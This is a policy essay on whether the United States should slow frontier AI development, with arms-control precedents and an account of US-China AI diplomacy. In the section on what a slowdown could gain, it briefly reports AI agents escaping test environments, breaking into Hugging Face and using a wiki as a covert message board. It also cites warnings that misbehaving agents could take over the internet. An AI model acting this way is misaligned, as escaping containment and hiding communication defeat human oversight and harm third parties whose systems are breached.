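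Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident. Recent estimates of the lead range from three to nine months. A government that believed the high figure could slow development for longer than its actual lead, and might not find out until a Chinese company released a better model. Frequent testing of Chinese models would help, but it would not cover models that companies keep private.

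The type of restriction affects how quickly the United States could recover from such a mistake. Companies could move chips from customers back to experiments within days if officials lifted a cap on research, but they would usually need another 18 to 24 months to build after a construction moratorium ended. A slowdown that voters force through local permits would therefore be harder to reverse in an emergency than one that limits research.

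### Whether a short lead decides anything

Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, reject the idea of an AI race because AI has no finish line. No rival could undo the first Moon landing, but a country that builds the best AI model may lead for only a few months. Ideas spread through published research, employees who change jobs and the models themselves. In commercial markets, customers can easily switch models and often choose a cheaper or faster one over the most capable.

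Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, both of which depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. By that reasoning, America's lead in chips and data centers should outlast its lead in models. This supports Parrack's emphasis on compute and suggests that losing data centers would be more serious than going a few months without a new model.

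Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that neither the United States nor China is likely to achieve lasting dominance. The evidence is consistent with that view, since the United States leads in models and chips while China leads in factory robots and open-weight downloads. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too.

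The main reply is that AI could soon improve itself fast enough to make a few months decisive. Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months meant that the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. That follows from a doubling time of 5.5 months:

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.7

If self-improving AI cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would mean the leader's AI could complete tasks about 21 times as long as the rival's AI could. With that advantage, the leader might find weaknesses in the rival's defenses or design weapons the rival could not match.

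Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would compound in this way, because research usually brings diminishing returns and self-improving AI would still have to wait for chips and electricity. They also expect a rival to catch up once its own systems begin improving themselves. In the formula, the follower reaches any given level 4.4 months after the leader, however large the capability gap becomes. Brose is therefore right that a follower could fall further behind in capability, but he goes too far in calling the loss permanent. It would be permanent only if the leader used those months to stop the follower from catching up.

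That might mean sabotaging Chinese data centers, or threatening a war that China could not survive. Arbel and Tokson think no American government should want this, and they note that much of China's nuclear arsenal is not connected to networks that AI could attack. China might also strike first if it expected to lose its ability to deter an attack. But an American official can accept all this and still fear that China would use a temporary lead against the United States. In that case, the reason to stay ahead is defensive, and having AI good enough to block an attack matters more than having the best model.

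Anthropic expects a lead to matter even without a superweapon. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States has protected its compute advantage and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, loose controls have let Chinese companies catch up. In either case, a country whose models others depend on could influence safety standards and surveillance by deciding what to sell.

The forecast of rapid self-improvement also strengthens the case for restraint. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make other kinds of power irrelevant. Racing makes the most sense for someone who thinks that self-improving AI is close, that developers can control it, and that China would misuse it. If developers cannot control it, the country that builds it first may just be the first to have an accident.

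### What a slowdown could gain

Caution may delay AI development less than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and used a German software wiki as a message board. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, about as much as a severe data center moratorium might. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, though the evidence comes from one company, and its more careful competitors may have less to gain.

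A slowdown would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Theft could erase more of the country's lead than a year of slower research would. Parrack thinks frontier developers are not on course to stop a determined state from stealing their models and will probably need government help.

A construction ban doesn't guarantee any of these benefits. A company that loses a building permit doesn't have to improve its security, and it might spend less on safety to keep its next model on schedule. A law aimed at research could require both better security and spending on safety. The fifth premise of the transfer argument, that no gain offsets the loss, is therefore more plausible for the restrictions that the American backlash has produced so far than for those that safety researchers propose.

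Public consent could be another gain. Wang, who wants the United States to extend its lead, thinks Americans must settle their fears about AI first. Pennsylvania is trying to win that consent by requiring developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. Under Governor Josh Shapiro's order, they must also get local approval before the state reviews their applications. These rules will delay some projects, but if they persuade towns to accept others, the country could end up with more computing power than it would after years of lawsuits and local bans. It is too early to know whether the rules will persuade towns.

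### To whom leadership would pass

China is likely to benefit only if the whole American industry slows down. If one company holds back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, its customers can turn to OpenAI or Google, and if one state bans data centers, other states get the investment.

A national ban on data center construction could also benefit countries that have spare power and can buy American chips. OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025. American companies could train models there, so the United States might keep its lead in models while losing some control over the computers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. On that view, it matters a good deal whether displaced data centers go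 to an ally such as Canada or to an autocracy in the Gulf.

China's most immediate gain from an American construction ban might be customers. If American AI services became more expensive or more limited, a business in Brazil or Indonesia could download a free Chinese model and run it on its own computers. American developers might keep the best models and still lose much of the market. That loss would matter most to people like Leavy, who define leadership as having others build on your technology.

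If Europe or Britain slowed down alone, most of the benefit would go to American companies. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, is much smaller than its American rivals. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market. European customers who lost a local supplier would probably buy more from these companies, much as American farmers gained most from Europe's refusal to grow GM crops. Some might choose Chinese open-weight models instead, to avoid depending on the United States.

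Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British limit on data centers would hardly affect DeepMind, since Google has computing power in many countries. A limit on frontier research could affect it, but Google could move the work and many of the researchers to California.

Europe's greatest strength in AI is making the machines that print advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of the most advanced machines, and every leading American and Taiwanese chip designer or producer depends on them. A European pause in training models or building data centers would leave that monopoly intact.

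## Whether unilateral restraint helps or hurts international agreement

A country that slows its AI development alone loses ground only while its rivals keep going. An agreement that also bound them would remove most of that risk, so it matters whether slowing down first makes an agreement more likely. Some advocates of restraint expect rivals to follow the country's example. Critics answer that slowing down first gives away a concession the country could have traded for restraint by its rivals.

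### Negotiating abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must then get the result accepted at home. Putnam called the set of deals that would pass at home a "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only on a deal in both win-sets.

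A US treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can block one. Presidents can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, though they may still need Congress to pass a law or provide money. In China, the domestic audience is the Communist Party leadership, the military and perhaps the largest technology companies.

When few deals could win approval at home (a small "win-set"), talks are more likely to fail, but the terms can be better if they succeed. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator whose hands are tied can credibly refuse to make concessions. An American negotiator who says the Senate would never accept a weaker deal may get a stronger one. But if the Senate would accept almost nothing, the other side has little reason to keep talking.

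Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many days a company must wait before using a new AI model to help build the next one.

| Situation | Shortest wait the Senate would ratify | Longest wait Beijing would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backlash | 20 days | 60 days | 20–60 days |
| Moderate backlash | 45 days | 60 days | 45–60 days |
| Strong backlash | 75 days | 60 days | None |
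| US law already requires 45 days | 45 days | 30 days | None |
| US law requires 45 days but lapses unless China matches it | 45 days | 60 days | 45–60 days |

A moderate backlash helps the American negotiator, because only deals close to what American voters want can pass. If the backlash is strong, no deal is acceptable to both countries. In the fourth row, the United States has already adopted the restraint for which Beijing would have accepted a 60-day wait, so Beijing offers less. If the American law lapses unless China matches it, Beijing again has to give something in return for that restraint.

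The example assumes that the Senate mainly worries that a treaty would be too weak. In practice, the senators most likely to block an AI treaty are those who fear China more than AI. If voters replaced some of them in a backlash, the American win-set would grow. The negotiator would then have less leverage but a better chance of a deal.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a book of case studies that Putnam co-edited, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic was usually ineffective, partly because leaders preferred to stay flexible.

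### Small steps that invite a reply

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to start reducing tension without a prior bargain, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries out each one on schedule, whether or not its rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to respond with a step of the rival's choosing. The rival must be able to check each step, and no step may destroy the government's ability to defend itself. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists that move and leaves the invitation open.

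Osgood thought enemies tended to dismiss each other's offers as tricks but would find a record of completed steps harder to dismiss. In laboratory bargaining games, people who announced cooperative moves and then made them tended to get more cooperation in return. The players were mostly students with little to lose, so the experiments are weak evidence about governments.

A moratorium that voters impose resembles one of Osgood's steps because it is public and doesn't depend on the other side making a concession first. But it comes with no invitation to reciprocate, and the government may be unable to follow it with a larger step.

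### What happened when governments went first

The Cold War and its aftermath provide several tests.

| Unilateral step | Response | Could the other side check? | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union signed a treaty, then broke it in secret | No | Some pressure, mainly over chemical weapons |
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1985–1987 | US kept testing | Yes | Large American movement, but it failed to change policy |
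| US withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Soviet Union replied within eight days | Only partly | Little in the US; earlier opposition in Germany |
| US stops nuclear tests, 1992 | Russia's pause continued; China stopped in 1996 | Yes | Activists worked through Congress |

**Biological weapons.** In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. Newspapers and members of Congress began asking questions about chemical and biological weapons, and President Richard Nixon ordered a review. On November 25, 1969, he renounced biological weapons unconditionally. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

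In 1971 Moscow dropped its demand for a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders soon set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that became the center of a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the program's real size after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the program in 1992.

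Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons helped produce a treaty, but the Soviet Union violated it. The renunciation may not even have reassured Moscow, since Soviet scientists later said their superiors had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States lost little militarily because it still had nuclear weapons. Frontier AI would be harder to give up, since most American officials consider it essential and have no substitute for it.

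**Nuclear tests.** The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the pause several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. His approach was close to what Osgood had recommended. The Reagan administration still carried out more than 20 tests during the pause, saying it needed them to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

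Americans who wanted a freeze on nuclear weapons held huge demonstrations and won most of the state referendums on a freeze in 1982. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Democrats dropped the measure that October to avoid undercutting Reagan just before he met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, Iceland. They accepted the argument that Congress should not give away what a president might trade. The two leaders left the meeting without an agreement.

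Protest then helped stop nuclear testing in the Soviet Union itself. After radioactive gas leaked from the Semipalatinsk site in 1989, a mass movement in Kazakhstan forced officials to cancel many planned explosions, and the republic's government closed the site in 1991. Kazakhs could organize because Gorbachev had loosened political controls, which China's leaders have not done.

American nuclear tests stopped in September 1992 because Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush objected to the moratorium but signed the bill, partly because it also funded a giant physics laboratory in Texas and he was running for re-election. The law allowed a few more tests until 1996 and none after that unless another country tested. President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium even after China tested a bomb in October 1993. China used the years of American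 restraint to finish its own test series, which continued until July 1996 while it negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It signed the treaty that September.

In 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and the treaty has never taken effect. Even so, none of the five original nuclear powers announced a nuclear explosion for nearly three decades after 1996. They had finished most of the tests they wanted, computers could do some of the remaining work, and a worldwide network of seismic stations would probably have detected a secret test. A pause in AI training has none of these advantages, because developers want to train every new generation of models and training runs produce no seismic signal to detect.

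On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on October 5, and Yeltsin announced further cuts in January 1992. The two countries withdrew many thousands of warheads without negotiating a treaty.

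Both governments had strong reasons of their own. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush and Gorbachev both feared that the Soviet state would lose control of its weapons. The weapons had also lost much of their purpose when Soviet troops began leaving central Europe. West German voters had strongly opposed new short-range missiles, which would have exploded mostly on German soil. The exchange could happen quickly because neither government waited to agree on inspections. But when American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises, they had no treaty right to inspect.

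These cases give Osgood's approach some support, but rivals reciprocated when the weapons had become a burden to them too. Reagan's refusal to join Gorbachev's pause is the best evidence against relying on example alone, because the pause was long, public and easy to check.

### Restraint that a government cannot trade

Restraint forced by voters has one diplomatic advantage, which is credibility. A rival might suspect that a president's offer to slow down was a trick, but nobody could stage dozens of local referendums against data centers. Satellites can also show whether builders have stopped work. Chinese leaders therefore have good evidence that American politics limits how fast companies can build.

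However, a US president does not control most of those limits. A negotiator could not offer to keep a county's ban in return for a Chinese concession, or threaten to lift it if Beijing refused. Congress or a treaty could override local rules, but a president who asked for that power would have to oppose the voters whose anger was supposed to provide the leverage.

Beijing could also wait to negotiate. Withheld permits reduce computing capacity only after a long delay, so Chinese officials who expected a large effect would do better to negotiate after it arrived. But they could not be sure that it would arrive, since Texas resumed reviewing permits within two months of freezing them. If Beijing expected the restrictions to collapse, it might make concessions now for a treaty that made them permanent. It would have reason to do so only if the restrictions threatened American AI development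 enough to matter and seemed unlikely to last without a treaty.

Export licenses are easier to bargain with because the president controls them. The most advanced American chip that China can buy with a license is Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chips. If so, permission to buy them is worth little to Beijing, and Washington would have to offer better chips to get a significant concession.

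The US nuclear test moratorium of 1992 suggests a better design. Congress made the long-term ban depend on what other countries did, so the United States could respond if one of them cheated. Similarly, a law that slowed frontier training but expired unless China accepted similar limits would give a president something to offer China. Opponents of a local data center have little reason to demand such a clause, because a Chinese commitment would not reduce the noise in their town.

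### When the public pushes for a treaty

Public pressure can also make a government more willing to negotiate. In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and children's teeth, and people in many countries campaigned against testing. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The campaigns were not the only cause, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

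The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty removed the harm that people had noticed, radioactive fallout, but did not stop the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. An AI agreement that responded only to public anger could similarly regulate deepfakes or electricity prices but not the training of AI models.

The closest precedent for today's data center protests is the fight over missile defense. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The army began choosing sites near Boston, Chicago and Seattle, and suburban residents objected to having nuclear weapons nearby. In 1969 Nixon moved the planned sites to remote missile fields and renamed the system Safeguard. The move calmed suburban residents, but their protests had already helped make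 missile defense a national issue. That August, Safeguard survived in the Senate by a single vote. Three years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites.

Both sides of the current debate can cite this case. Local opposition spread into national politics and made the government more interested in a treaty. But Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger maintained that Moscow had signed only because Congress kept the Safeguard missile defense program going. One more vote against Safeguard might have ended American missile defense without a Soviet concession in return, and it's impossible to know whether the Soviet Union would then have limited its own defenses.

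In each of these cases, the president decided he wanted an agreement. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Until January 2029, Congress can't make him negotiate, but it can hold hearings, pay for research on verification and attach conditions to spending bills he wants, as it did to Bush's in 1992.

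### The plan to pace the frontier

Many people who build AI think that nobody can safely slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, urged Washington to back international work on tools that could control the speed of automated AI development. Its 1,171 signatories are employees of frontier AI companies and include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, only for the ability to do so, which today would mean ways to check what other developers are training.

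Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of misbehaving agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He estimated that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to work on safety.

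His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can verify its safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

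Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, reports that evaluators have begun work. It also proposes legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of the frontier. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. It is also delaying the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

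These actions look much like Osgood's steps. Anthropic announced them publicly, they are small enough not to ruin the company, and the evaluators give outsiders some means of checking them. But they are aimed mainly at OpenAI and Google. American competitors have reason to respond in kind because they share a legal system with Anthropic and may face the same law, while a Chinese company gains six weeks on Anthropic whether or not it responds.

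Amodei's approach to China is much less conciliatory. He wants cooperation on safety but also tighter limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Osgood's strategy let a government keep its defenses while making concessions, but Amodei's controls would also hold the rival back. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related objection to starting with a closed group of states. Any country's AI could help someone build a biological weapon that threatens everyone, and a group that excludes much of the world will find it hard to verify compliance or seem legitimate.

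### How Beijing responded

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. ABC News reported that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan observes that the ministry treated an executive's personal essay almost as if it were White House policy.

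Chinese commentators also doubted that the slowdown was real. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Global Times chose experts who agreed with its editorial line, so their comments are better evidence of what Beijing wants said than of what Chinese leaders believe. Still, Osgood would have expected this suspicion, since the proposal to slow down came with a proposal to hold China back.

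Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced computing power. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for more chips in return for limits on training, but more chips would help China break those limits later.

Chinese leaders have publicly addressed AI safety. The head of China's security ministry has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, and President Xi Jinping said at the launch of a Chinese-led AI organization that AI should always be under human control. Neither mentioned slower development in these statements.

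### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials think such talks give Washington a better idea of China's advances and weaknesses. The two sides held their first AI dialogue in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

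Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This modest aim requires no limit on either country. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

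Competition continued alongside the talks. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because it considered the risk of illegal diversion to China too high. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

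The leaders met anyway. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Both countries give up little by making such a promise, because their armed forces want to keep control of their weapons and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether they comply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

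### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that talks of this kind can only hurt the United States. In their view, China favors AI agreements because it is behind, so a general slowdown would help it catch up, and because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War as precedents.

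They also think verification is close to impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing email and help design a protein with no visible change in the hardware. They would rather deny China chips, tools and cloud access while the United States moves as fast as it can.

The Soviet biological weapons program supports their warning about treaties without inspections. But their history leaves out treaties that worked better. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side destroyed a whole class of missiles while the other's inspectors watched. The United States accused Russia of violating that treaty in 2014 and withdrew from it in 2019, but by then it had lasted three decades.

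Their two main claims are also in tension. If Washington can track chips and chipmaking tools well enough to keep them from China, some of the same methods could help verify a limit on very large training runs. They reply that current controls leak badly. That is true, and smuggled chips would also be a problem for a treaty. But a leak of a few thousand chips matters less to a treaty that limits only the largest runs, at least until better training methods let developers do the same work with less computing power.

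Whether a slowdown favors the country that is behind depends on its terms. An equal cap on training would hurt the leader more because it would stop the leader from using its extra chips. A waiting period between models would delay each country about equally and could leave the lead roughly as it was.

### The case for testing China's willingness

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report written by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress before the September talks, argues that the two governments need a shared interest but don't need to trust each other. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that escaped control could cause chaos in China wherever it was built. Chinese leaders probably worry most about an American company releasing something dangerous under pressure from investors. If so, they would gain from American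 safety rules and might offer something to make those rules last.

The report cites a Chinese state television post that seemed to set two conditions for talks: Washington should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should show that any rules also bind American companies, with outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has nearly met the second condition, partly because Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Public pressure at home may help diplomacy directly, since state laws that voters support help American officials answer the charge that they want to restrain only China.

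The report proposed five results for the September talks, and the governments have achieved only part of the list.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent safety warnings | Both sides agreed to it; procedures are not public |
| A shared definition of a genuine security threat | No public sign of one |
| A working group on pacing | A dialogue exists, but neither side has committed to discuss pacing |
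| A joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI | No public sign of one |
| A presidential statement on loss of control | A reported understanding on military decisions instead |

On September 8, Bessent had already dismissed a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". If he was making Chinese participation a condition, evidence that China would pause could change the American position. But neither government has much incentive to raise the idea first. IFP, an American technology policy think tank, suggests a less demanding start. The two countries would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify a later agreement.

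One of the five proposals, that American companies publish their best methods for keeping AI under control, would make sense even if China did nothing in return. Chinese developers could use these methods in models that people download worldwide, which would make the United States safer from Chinese accidents without slowing American research. Some of the methods might also make Chinese models more useful and therefore more competitive, so companies would have to decide case by case what to release.
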